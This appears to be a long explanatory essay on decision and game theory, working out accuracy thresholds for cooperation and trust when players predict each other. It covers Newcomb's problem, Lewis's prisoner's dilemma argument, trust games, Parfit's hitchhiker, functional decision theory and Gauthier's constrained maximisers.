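The last row of the table is the game Lewis uses to argue that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Two prisoners sit apart, each next to a transparent box holding $1,000, which they may take or leave. Leaving the $1,000 earns a prisoner nothing but gives the partner $1 million. To each prisoner, this looks like Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on the partner's choice rather than a prediction.

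Lewis thought that this exception was inessential. The forecast in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, and nobody has to think of it as a forecast. The million only has to depend on some process that the player cannot influence and whose outcome is evidence about the player's choice. One such process is to build a replica of the player, put it in the same situation and see what it does. Another person in the same situation is also a replica, usually a poor one, but a poor replica may be enough when the threshold is 50.05%.

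In this reading, h is the probability that the partner cooperates given that one cooperates, and f is that probability given that one defects. Neither prisoner has to predict anything. Lewis would still have taken the thousand, however alike the prisoners were, for the same causal reason that he favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose a player has no idea how common cooperation is and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The player's own choice is then a sample of one from which to estimate what a stranger will do. Someone who cooperates should put the chance that the next person cooperates at two in three, and someone who defects should put it at one in three. J is therefore 1/3, which is enough for any donation game in which b is more than three times c. It is not enough for the customary payoffs, because the accuracy is 66.7% and the threshold is 71.4%.

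This evidence quickly weakens as the player learns about other people. After the player has watched n strangers face the same decision, J is 1/(n + 3). After a thousand strangers, J is just below 0.001, and even an evidential theorist should then take Lewis's $1,000 (own calculation, which treats one's own choice as no more informative than anyone else's).

People seem to predict what others will do from their own tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Orbell and Dawes in which players could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. Those who expected cooperation seem to have based this on their own tendency to cooperate rather than on insight into their opponent's character.

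Lewis recognised that two prisoners might not meet even his low threshold. They may be too different from each other, they may both tend to choose at random, or the million may not be large enough compared with the thousand. Badici gives an example of the last case, in which the larger prize is only $1,100 and the required reliability is above 95.45%. Below the threshold, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend defecting.

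The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. According to Badici, he argued in 2013 that prisoners face a Newcomb problem only if they know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But prisoners that confident of choosing alike can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one exploits the other, and without those outcomes they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

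Badici replies, correctly, that Lewis never needed such a high degree of similarity. At an accuracy of 50.05%, the prisoners choose differently in almost half of all games, and at the 5/7 threshold for the customary payoffs they still do so in two games out of seven, so all four outcomes can occur. The objection has some force only when the prisoners are nearly certain to choose alike. A reviewer of Bermúdez's later chapter on the subject, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*The Prisoner's Dilemma*), doubts that the objection works even then. Most people think that rational players can reach only joint defection, and nobody concludes from this that they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013) also sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*.

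Bermúdez later added that a prisoner faces another person with goals of their own, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the player and has no preferences about the outcome. Badici answers that the predictor at least prefers true forecasts to false ones. But wanting to be right is very different from wanting to exploit a cooperator, so Bermúdez seems to have found a real difference between the problems. This difference affects whether the other player can be relied on to cooperate after a favourable forecast, but not the predicted party's threshold, which depends only on that party's payoffs.

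The philosopher J. Howard Sobel made a narrower objection in 1985 that matters more for the threshold. Two prisoners may be almost certain to choose alike for unrelated reasons. If 99% of people defect, two strangers will make the same choice about 98% of the time. But a player who cooperates is no more likely to meet a cooperator than one who defects, so J is zero and cooperating does not pay (own example). Badici accepts that such cases exist but replies that Lewis's replicas must reason similarly, not just make the same choice.

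### Similar strangers

The psychologist Ilan Fischer reached the same formula through a theory of how people choose, called "subjective expected relative similarity". A player estimates the probability that the opponent will make the same choice and cooperates if that probability exceeds (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)), which Fischer calls the game's similarity threshold. According to *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, the theory implies that people cooperate more when the partner seems more similar and when the threshold is lower, and that these two influences interact.

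Fischer and colleagues tested the theory on 504 students, who came to the laboratory in pairs. The two students sat side by side with a small curtain between them and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's hits and misses or from a tossed coin. They kept their first six guesses hidden from each other, and the experimenter displayed the next six on a board. Each student then went to a separate cubicle and played a single game for money against the other by sealing a choice in an envelope. Before learning the result, they marked on a line how similar the other person's thinking was to their own.

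Each pair played one of eight games. Two were prisoner's dilemmas. Three were games of chicken, in which joint defection is the worst outcome for both players, and three were "battles of the sexes", in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about how. The same reasoning gives a similarity threshold for each game, and outside the prisoner's dilemma the threshold can be below 0.5.

| Share who cooperated | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the sexes |
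|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.35 | not possible | 95.2% | 80.0% |
| Threshold 0.61 | 73.6% | 62.7% | 47.4% |
| Threshold 0.83 | 43.5% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| Partner rated in lower half of similarity scale | 46.8% | 51.1% | 44.8% |
| Partner rated in upper half of similarity scale | 64.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

Both patterns are in the direction Fischer expected. The evidence for the threshold is stronger, because the researchers assigned the games at random. But a higher threshold also meant less to gain from cooperating. The highest payoff in every game was 20 and the lowest was 1, so the gap between R and P must have been about 12 points in the easier prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the harder one (own calculation). Many theories of cooperation would therefore predict less cooperation in the harder game.

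The similarity ratings are weaker evidence. The researchers did not manipulate similarity, and the students gave their ratings after they had chosen, so those who had cooperated may have told themselves that their partner was like them. Perceived similarity did correlate with the number of matching guesses on the board, at 0.37. But a mark on a line between "not similar at all" and "maximally similar" is not a probability, so the experiment can't show whether people switched to cooperation at the calculated threshold.

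Sobel's point also applies to Fischer's rule. In the easier prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of the students cooperated. If partners had chosen independently of each other, they would have made the same choice 61% of the time, which is almost exactly the threshold for that game (own calculation). Yet J would have been zero, and each student would have earned more by defecting. A player who wants to use Fischer's rule must therefore estimate both how likely the partner is to cooperate if the player cooperates and how likely the partner is to defect if the player defects. The overall rate of matching choices can be high even when one of these probabilities is very low.

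### Players who give themselves away

Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, start instead from the idea that people may give away their intentions. Someone who meant to cooperate and then decides to defect may look guilty, and the other player may notice. In their model, a player who intends to cooperate believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β, and that after a switch to defection, the other player would notice with probability α and defect in return.

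In a donation game, a player who sticks to cooperation expects β(b − c) − (1 − β)c, which simplifies to βb − c. A player who switches keeps c but receives b only if the other would have cooperated and also fails to notice, so the expected payoff is (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, or

αβb ≥ c.

This threshold is the same as in the donation game. The hit rate h is β, the false-alarm rate f is (1 − α)β, and the difference between them, J, is αβ. If a player thinks the other has an 80% chance of cooperating (β) and a 50% chance of noticing a change of mind (α), then h is 0.8, f and J are both 0.4, and cooperating is worthwhile if b is at least 2.5 times c.

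In the model, being easy to read is not enough for cooperation to pay. If α is 1, meaning that the other player notices every defector, J is still only β. A player who expects the other to cooperate 30% of the time needs a benefit more than three times the cost, however good the other is at reading faces. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the condition is β(4α − 1) ≥ 1. Even if the other player is certain to cooperate with anyone who seems honest, they must notice at least half of all changes of mind (own derivation).

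A causal decision theorist should accept this argument, unlike Lewis's, because the player's change of mind causes the guilty look, which causes the other player to defect. But in an anonymous experiment on a computer, nobody can see anyone's face, so α should be zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs no longer apply. As possible support, they cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more to a common pool and litter less. Fear of a bad reputation would explain those results equally well, and Capraro and Halpern consider it another reason to worry about being translucent. In either case, the threshold explains why such people cooperate but doesn't show that cooperating earns them more money.

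Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule. W. D. Hamilton argued in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness. In simple models, r is the amount by which carrying a gene for helping raises the chance that the relative carries it too, so it takes the place of J in the inequality. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost, the same threshold as for a predictor that is right 75% of the time.

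### The predictor's own temptation

Conditional cooperation requires the predictor to cooperate whenever it forecasts cooperation, even though it would earn more by defecting, by T − R if the forecast is right and by P − S if it is wrong. With the customary payoffs the gain is 2 points or 1 point, and in a donation game it is always c. If the predictor always defects, h and f are both zero, and the predicted party has no reason to cooperate either, however accurate the forecasts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The first farmer would be helped today and could decide tomorrow whether to return the help. He would then know what the other had done, which is as good as a perfect forecast, but he would have nothing to gain by helping in return. The second farmer foresees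 this and refuses to help today, and both lose their harvests. So something besides accuracy must bind the predictor, such as a program that it cannot change, a disposition like Gauthier's constrained maximization, the prospect of future dealings, or a penalty for betrayal larger than anything it could gain.

Brams and Kilgour leave the prisoner's dilemma out of their analysis for this reason. They study games in which the predictor has no dominant choice and therefore wants to know what the other player will do. In three of these games, the predicted player has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma player, but the predictor prefers to answer cooperation with cooperation, so nothing has to bind the predictor to do so. With the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as payoffs, the predicted player should cooperate when the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. They use one of these games to model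 the conflict between Iran and Israel over nuclear weapons that led to the 2015 agreement.

It can be hard to tell whether a predictor is tempted. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to choose between a naval blockade and an air strike while forecasting whether the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles. Many analysts describe the crisis as a game of chicken, in which the United States most wanted to strike while the Soviets backed down. Brams and Kilgour disagree, citing Kennedy's offer to lift the blockade and promise not to invade if the missiles were removed, and his brother Robert's fear that an immediate attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". If they are right, Kennedy preferred a blockade to an air strike as long as the Soviets would withdraw, so he had no reason to betray them after correctly forecasting that they would. If the usual account is right,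 the Soviets needed some other assurance that he would not attack.

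## Trust games need two thresholds

In a trust game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor (the trustor) needs no binding commitment to act on a favourable forecast. But the trustor can lose a lot if the forecast is wrong, so the trustor and the trustee each need the predictor to reach a minimum accuracy, and these two thresholds depend on different payoffs.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* gives an example in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. An honest robot splits the profit with her, and a dishonest one keeps her money. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars.

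| Trustor's payoff, trustee's payoff | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Trustor declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The letters from the prisoner's dilemma fit this game too. If the trustee honours the trust, each side gets R = 20. If the trustor declines, each gets P = 0. If the trustee betrays the trust, the trustor gets S = −100 and the trustee gets T = 100. If Alice knows nothing about the robot except these payoffs, she should decline, because Bob earns 80 more by betraying her than by dealing honestly.

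### When trusting pays

Let q be the probability that the trustee will honour the trust. Trusting is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average and declining is worth P, so trusting pays when

q > (P − S)/(R − S).

Alice's threshold is 100/120, or 83.3%. With an 80% chance of honest dealing, she would lose an average of 4 by accepting.

In *Foundations of social theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman expressed the same condition as odds. A person should trust when q/(1 − q) exceeds L/G, where L is the loss from betrayal (P − S) and G is the gain from honoured trust (R − P). Alice needs odds better than five to one. The economist Partha Dasgupta had already calculated such a threshold for a numerical example in 1988, as Diekmann and Przepiorka note in *Signaling Trustworthiness* (2006).

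Kretschmer quotes Coleman's description of trust situations as "a subclass of those involving risk", along with Deutsch's narrower 1962 definition. For Deutsch, to trust is to make oneself vulnerable to someone whose behaviour one does not control, when the loss from abuse (L) would exceed the potential gain (G). The threshold is then always above 50%. Kreps's trustor, who risks 5 to gain 10, has a threshold of only 33.3% and would not count as trusting in Deutsch's sense.

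The loss can include more than money. Harvey James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) describes a version of the condition by Snijders and Keren that uses the trustor's utilities, so regret at having trusted the wrong person can be part of the loss. If betrayal would hurt Alice as much as losing another $50,000, L is 150 and her threshold rises to 88.2% (own calculation). Betrayal aversion also raises the threshold.

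### What a forecast adds

To turn a forecast into the probability q, Alice needs the base rate of trustworthiness, written π here. A favourable forecast comes from an honest trustee with probability πh and from a dishonest one with probability (1 − π)f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of honesty after a favourable forecast is therefore

q = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The formula is simpler as odds: q/(1 − q) is the likelihood ratio h/f multiplied by the base-rate odds π/(1 − π). Putting this into Coleman's condition gives

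h/f > [(1 − π)/π] × [(P − S)/(R − P)].

James derives this inequality from Heiner's 1983 model of when people can rely on their own judgement. Diekmann and Przepiorka derive it for trustees who signal their honesty.

In Alice's game, h/f must be more than 5 times (1 − π)/π. If half of all trustees are honest, h/f must exceed 5. If only a tenth are honest, it must exceed 45. For a predictor with equal error rates, these thresholds require accuracies above 83.3% and 97.8% respectively. The table compares trusting everybody with trusting only after a favourable forecast. Declining always yields 0. All the figures were calculated for this report.

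| Base rate of honesty | Average from trusting everybody | Accuracy must exceed | Average from following a 90% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −98.8 | 99.8% | −9.7 |
| 10% | −88 | 97.8% | −7.2 |
| 50% | −40 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 50% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 8 | 64.3% | 15.2 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 95.2% | 17.7 |

If one in ten trustees is honest, Alice loses money by relying on a 90% accurate predictor. Out of 1,000 trustees, 100 are honest, and the predictor correctly identifies 90 of them. It also mistakes 90 of the 900 dishonest trustees for honest ones. Half of its favourable forecasts are therefore wrong, and Alice gains 20 from each of the 90 honest trustees she trusts but loses 100 to each of the 90 dishonest ones.

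When the base rate is above 83.3%, trusting everybody pays, so a forecast is useful only if it can give Alice a good reason not to trust someone. Suppose that 90% of trustees are honest and the predictor is right 60% of the time. After an unfavourable forecast, the chance of honesty is still 85.7%, so she should trust anyway. The forecast is worth heeding only when p/(1 − p) exceeds 9/5, which requires an accuracy above about 64%. At a base rate of 99%, following even a predictor that is right 90% of the time does more harm than good, because most of the people it flags as dishonest are honest.

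The required accuracy is lowest when the base rate is exactly 83.3%. Alice is then indifferent between trusting and declining, so any real evidence is enough to decide her choice. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt find a similar pattern when the trustor has to pay for information. The information is worth buying only if the base rate is fairly close to the trust threshold.

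James objects that conditions like Coleman's make trust trivially obvious and leave out cases in which someone trusts a person with poor prospects or refuses to trust someone with good ones. In his example, an employer hires one worker from a group with a good average record and another from a group with a worse one, then learns that the first is a cheat and the second has high moral standards, and so trusts only the second. But Coleman's condition supports the same decision if q is the probability that a worker is honest given everything the employer has learned about them. With a 90% accurate predictor, a person from a group that is 90% honest has a 50% chance of being honest after an unfavourable forecast, while a person from a group that is 50% honest has a 90% chance after a favourable one.

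A base rate from one game may also be wrong for another. James cites experimental evidence from Snijders and Keren that trustees honour trust less often when they have more to gain by betraying it. If Alice takes her base rate from a game in which betrayal pays Bob 30, she will probably be too optimistic about one in which it pays him 100.

Trustees can also provide the evidence themselves. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's model, trustees can pay to send a signal, such as a guarantee, which usually costs honest people less. The shares of honest and dishonest trustees who find the signal worth sending then act as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With Alice's payoffs, the signal would separate the two groups perfectly if it cost every honest trustee less than 20 and every dishonest one more than 100 (own calculation). If there are so many honest trustees that Alice would have trusted everybody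 without the signal, it protects her from betrayal but costs them money.

Diekmann and Przepiorka also ran a field experiment on eBay, in which new sellers with no reputation auctioned memory cards. With 50 of the planned 84 auctions complete, they estimated that a verified identity raised the winning bid by about €1.30, roughly a tenth of the price. The estimate fell to about €1.10 and became less certain when they controlled for listing order. Buyers evidently valued verification, but the experiment did not measure how much more often verified sellers were honest, which we would need to know to calculate the likelihood ratio.

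### When honouring pays

The trustee's threshold, like those of the predicted parties in the earlier games, does not depend on the base rate. The average payoffs of the two policies are:

Honouring: hR + (1 − h)P

Betraying: fT + (1 − f)P

Subtracting P from both leaves h(R − P) and f(T − P), so a policy of honouring pays when

h/f > (T − P)/(R − P).

Bob would gain 100 by betraying Alice and 20 by honouring her trust, so h/f must exceed 5. With equal error rates, this again requires an accuracy above 83.3%. The threshold matches Alice's at a base rate of one half only because Bob happens to gain exactly as much from betrayal as she loses. In Kreps's game, the corresponding accuracies are 33.3% for the trustor and 60% for the trustee, so trustors would trust without any forecast at a base rate of one half. In the example of the AI assistant managing Alice's savings, the accuracies are 80%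 and 85.7% (own calculations).

In the donation game the condition depended on the difference h − f, because a cooperator gives up c whatever the forecast. A trustee, however, gives up something only if the trustor trusts. Honest and dishonest trustees both get P after an unfavourable forecast, so the comparison between them depends only on how often each kind gets a favourable one. If the predictor gives both kinds favourable forecasts half as often, both average payoffs halve (since P is 0), and the same policy remains better.

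The two predictors with a discrimination of 0.60 now give opposite results. With h = 0.90 and f = 0.30, the ratio is 3, and Bob averages 18 by honouring and 30 by betraying. With h = 0.62 and f = 0.02, the ratio is 31, and he averages 12.4 by honouring and 2 by betraying. A predictor that approves 6% of honest trustees still makes honouring the better choice if it approves only 1% of dishonest ones. But Bob then averages 1.2 by honouring and 1 by betraying, so a very small penalty for honesty would lead him to betray (own calculations).

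Bob may also deal with many trustors who differ in skill. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) describes a population in which some trustors recognise dishonest trustees perfectly and the others know nothing. If the others trust blindly, then with Alice's and Bob's payoffs, Bob does better by being honest only when more than 80% of trustors are informed (own calculation from the paper's condition). The likelihood ratio gives the same result. Every trustor trusts an honest trustee, so h is 1. Only the uninformed trust a dishonest one, so f is their share of the population, and a larger share makes dishonesty more attractive to every trustee. The ratio h/f exceeds 5 only if that share is below 20%.

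### When only one side gains

A predictor can be accurate enough to help Alice but too inaccurate to give Bob a financial reason to be honest. If 90% of trustees are honest and the predictor is right 75% of the time, Alice does better by following its forecasts than by trusting everybody. But Bob averages 15 by honouring her trust and 25 by betraying it, so Alice's profits depend on most trustees being honest for some other reason, such as conscience.

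The predictor can also be accurate enough for Bob but not for Alice. This happens if 10% of trustees are honest and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If Alice followed its forecasts, Bob would average 18 by honouring and 10 by betraying. But she would lose money by following them, so she trusts nobody, and Bob earns nothing by being honest.

The share of honest trustees may change as trustees learn which behaviour earns more. In one model by Berninghaus and colleagues, the type of trustee that earns more becomes more common, while trustors respond rationally to what they know. With Alice's and Bob's payoffs and a free predictor that is right 90% of the time, the model has two thresholds, at 35.7% and 97.8% honest trustees (own calculation from their formulas). Below 35.7%, trustors don't trust even after a favourable forecast, so honesty has no advantage. Between the thresholds, trustors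 follow the forecasts, honest trustees earn more, and honesty spreads. Above 97.8%, betrayal is so rare that trustors trust even after an unfavourable forecast, and dishonest trustees earn 100 while honest ones earn 20. The honest share therefore settles at about 97.8%. It cannot reach 100%, because trustors who are never betrayed have no reason to follow the forecasts, and betrayal is then profitable.

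So whether a given accuracy is enough to support trust depends on the share of trustees who are honest at the start. A predictor that is right 90% of the time can raise that share from 40% to nearly 98%, but it has no effect if the share starts at 30%.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a trustee who suffers because he is both untrustworthy and easy to read. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for a ride home, where he keeps his money. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he knows that once he is home he will have nothing to gain by paying. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver sees that he doesn't believe his own promise and leaves him there for the night.

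*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with higher stakes. The hitchhiker is dying, and death would be as bad for him as losing $1 million. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

Being left in the desert gives the hitchhiker P, which can be set to zero. Being rescued and paying is worth R = $999,000 to him, and being rescued without paying is worth T = $1,000,000. Paying is therefore the better policy when h/f exceeds 1,000,000/999,000, or about 1.001. With equal error rates, the accuracy must exceed 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. This is slightly lower than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem with the same sums, because a one-boxer always gives up the $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker pays only if he is rescued. At 99% accuracy, a policy of paying is worth $989,010 on average and a policy of refusing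 $10,000 (own calculations).

The driver's threshold is also low. Suppose the ride costs her $50 in fuel and time. She gains $950 if the hitchhiker pays and loses $50 if he does not, so even if she cares only about money, she should stop for anyone with more than a 5% chance of paying. This can undermine the hitchhiker's reason to pay. If half of all stranded people would pay, she should rescue even those she expects to refuse, unless her forecasts are right more than 95% of the time (own calculation). A driver with 99% accuracy would leave them behind, but one with 90% accuracy would rescue everybody, so the hitchhiker would get the ride whether or not he was going to pay.

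Detecting lies is also not quite the same as predicting payment. Someone who sincerely intends to pay but changes his mind in the city will pass a perfect lie detector and become a false alarm. This can't happen with Parfit's hitchhiker, because he already knows what he will do when he gets home.

### After the rescue

Suppose the driver mistakenly rescues a hitchhiker who reconsiders whether to pay when he reaches the city. A causal decision theorist keeps the $1,000, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential theorist also keeps it, because he already knows he is safe, just as he takes both boxes when he can see the million. The low threshold therefore doesn't help either of them if the driver can foresee this reasoning.

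Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. To promise sincerely, he has to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit thinks it would be rational to become such a person, but that the payment itself would still be irrational according to the self-interest theory.

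Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue that the hitchhiker should pay even though he can see that he is already safe. In their functional decision theory, agents treat their decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best results. A driver who understands the hitchhiker has a model of his procedure in her head. If the procedure leads him to refuse once he is in the city, her model of it probably does too, so she probably never takes him there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would have been rational for him to bind himself to pay, it is rational to act as if he had, without a contract or advance planning.

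Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the hitchhiker's choice is equivalent to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent can already see the benefit and must decide whether to give up $1,000 that a predictor expected them to give up. At 99% accuracy, the policy of giving it up beats the policy of keeping it by the same average amount in both problems, $979,010 (own calculation). Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that people picture death in the desert more vividly than an empty box, or feel that they would be betraying someone who saved their life. If the reason is a feeling of duty, it changes the payoffs, and the two problems are no longer equivalent for people who feel it.

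Parfit has a counterexample to the principle that if it was rational to acquire a motive, it must be rational to act on it. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him, and he tells the robber to go ahead. Although it was rational to take the drug, he acts irrationally under its influence.

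The example refutes the general principle, but it does not settle what the hitchhiker should do. The drugged man's wild behaviour is a side effect of the state that protects him, whereas paying is the act the driver had to foresee. Someone who could calmly refuse to open the safe would not need the drug. Yudkowsky and Soares think that rational people can keep to a useful policy in this way without making themselves irrational.

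Under functional decision theory, the hitchhiker should pay a fallible driver only if her forecast depends on his decision procedure, and a high likelihood ratio does not guarantee this. Suppose the driver judges people by their shoes, and people with good shoes happen to pay far more often. Her forecasts may be accurate, but a hitchhiker in bad shoes will not improve his chances of a ride by becoming honest (own example). Similarly, Bob's own h and f may differ from the rates in the predictor's record. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure in this way, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

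Commitment avoids the dispute by changing what the hitchhiker wants to do in the city. Güth and colleagues mention promises and contracts as institutions that let people change their own later payoffs. If breaking the promise would cost the hitchhiker more than $1,000, he will pay out of self-interest, and paying will be rational under any decision theory. For Bob, the penalty would have to exceed 80, the difference between T and R. Guilt can have the same effect. Berninghaus and colleagues define a trustworthy person as one whose regret after a betrayal would outweigh the money gained. But a conscience is harder to inspect than a contract, so the driver still has to predict whether the hitchhiker has one.

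According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce think it is rational to favour paying before the rescue and to refuse afterwards. A hitchhiker who agreed with them would gladly sign a binding contract in the desert, but without one would refuse to pay in the city.

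## When both sides predict each other imperfectly

When two conditional cooperators meet in a prisoner's dilemma, each predicts what the other will do. A wrong prediction by either can spoil their cooperation, and defectors can gain when a conditional cooperator wrongly expects them to cooperate. The accuracy conditional cooperators need therefore also depends on how many defectors there are.

### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

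David Gauthier built the best-known model of this situation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to answer the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who accepts that it can be rational to make an agreement but asks why anyone should keep it when they would gain more by breaking it. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) contrasts Hobbes's answer, which relied on a sovereign who punishes people for breaking agreements, with Gauthier's argument that rational people would choose to become people who keep them.

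Gauthier called such people constrained maximisers. They cooperate with people they believe are constrained maximisers and defect against people they believe are straightforward maximisers. Straightforward maximisers always do whatever benefits them most at the time, so they defect in a single prisoner's dilemma.

Gauthier at first assumed that players were transparent, but made them merely translucent after Parfit pointed out this assumption.

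### How good recognition must be

Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let x be the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who then exploits the mistake. (Gauthier used p and q for these.) In all other cases both players defect and get P. If s is the share of constrained maximisers in the population and people meet at random, the average payoffs are:

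Constrained: P + sm(R − P) − (1 − s)x(P − S)

Straightforward: P + sx(T − P)

Subtracting P from both and dividing by sx(R − P) shows that constraint pays when

m/x > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − s)/s] × [(P − S)/(R − P)].

Both terms on the right appear in the trust game. The first is the likelihood ratio at which honouring trust becomes worthwhile, and the second is the ratio at which trusting becomes worthwhile when the base rate is s. A constrained maximiser gives up the chance to exploit others, as an honest trustee does, and risks being exploited, as a trustor does, so m/x must exceed the sum of the two thresholds.

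The table gives the required ratio for the customary payoffs and for evenly spaced payoffs of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The last column assumes the evenly spaced payoffs and that constrained maximisers cooperate in 80% of their meetings with each other. It shows how rarely straightforward maximisers must then succeed (own calculations).

| Share of constrained maximisers | m/x must exceed (5, 3, 1, 0) | m/x must exceed (1, ⅔, ⅓, 0) | If m is 80%, x must stay below |
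|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.11 | 37.9% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 26.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 6 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 11 | 7.3% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 101 | 0.8% |

Uzan-Milofsky describes the same pattern in Gauthier's argument. When constrained maximisers are common, they gain enough from each other to outweigh the losses from some exploitation, but when they are rare, they cooperate too seldom to make up for their losses. Mintoff likewise makes Gauthier's case for cooperation depend on others being cooperative enough and on people knowing enough about each other's dispositions.

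A simpler threshold, which leaves out the share of cooperators, can be much too low. In an essay that predates *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier claimed that constraint pays if it gives a person any chance of cooperating. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this. If being exploited is worth 0, the probability of detecting a straightforward maximiser, multiplied by the payoff for cooperation, must exceed the payoff for mutual defection. With the evenly spaced payoffs, detection must then succeed more than half the time. By the fuller formula, that is enough only if nearly everyone is constrained and constrained maximisers always recognise each other. Even if they always do, they must detect more than 66.7% of straightforward maximisers when they make up half the population, and more than 90.9% when they make up a tenth (own calculations).

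### Stable, but unable to start

Suppose that m is 90% and x is 15%, so that m/x is 6. With the evenly spaced payoffs, constraint pays if more than 20% of the population are constrained maximisers. At 30%, they average 0.388 and straightforward maximisers 0.363. At 10%, they average 0.318 and straightforward maximisers 0.343 (own calculations). If the more successful type becomes more common, constrained maximisers will take over from a start of 30%. Cooperation is then stable, because a lone straightforward maximiser earns 0.433 while the others earn 0.633. But a few constrained maximisers cannot establish cooperation in a population of straightforward maximisers. From a start of 10%, they die out, although they recognise each other just as well.

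This obstacle disappears if x is zero, because constrained maximisers then lose nothing by looking for each other. It also shrinks if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. A small group that trades mostly among its members can be well above the threshold even if it makes up only 1% of the population.

Keeping defectors out is harder when one act affects many people. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating cannot take steroids against that rival and stay clean against the rest. If each of seven rivals is 90% likely to stay clean and they decide independently, the chance that all seven do is only 48% (own calculation). Uzan-Milofsky also objects that Gauthier never explains how to exclude a detected defector from something like a road or a lighthouse, or what exclusion would cost. If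 it needs an expensive system of enforcement, Gauthier has not improved much on Hobbes's sovereign.

### When only one side recognises the other

In Gauthier's model, two constrained maximisers either both cooperate or both defect. But one might recognise the other without being recognised, and so cooperate with someone who defects by mistake. Franssen (1994) refines the argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* by allowing for such accidental exploitation.

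In a donation game, accidents of this kind turn out to help constrained maximisers (own derivation). Suppose that each player judges the other independently, with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. The average payoffs are:

Constrained: shb − [sh + (1 − s)f]c

Straightforward: sfb

Constraint pays when

h/f > [b + c(1 − s)/s] / (b − c).

The right side is Gauthier's threshold for a donation game, but the left side is now h/f instead of m/x. The false-alarm rate f equals x, since a straightforward maximiser defects anyway. But m is only h², because both players must recognise each other before both cooperate. The condition is therefore easier to meet, because h/f is larger than m/x. The evenly spaced payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2c, apart from a constant. With these payoffs, if half the population is constrained and the predictor errs equally often in both directions, the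 required accuracy is 75% with accidental exploitation and 79.1% without it.

The reason is that in an accident one constrained maximiser loses c while another gains b, and each is equally likely to be on either side. Together they do better than if both had defected. This holds in any prisoner's dilemma where P is less than the average of T and S, including the one with the customary payoffs. If R is also at least as high as that average, players gain at least as much from other people's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this property led Gauthier to give the prisoner's dilemma a central place in his moral philosophy.

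### Rational players or rule-followers

Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument works only for a single person joining a population that merely follows rules. The formula treats s as a fixed fact about the other people. If they are rational too, they are also choosing a disposition, and s depends on their choices.

The table shows this choice for two players with the customary payoffs, when m is 80% and x is 20% (own calculations).

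| Row's average, Column's average | Column constrained | Column straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Row constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Row straightforward** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

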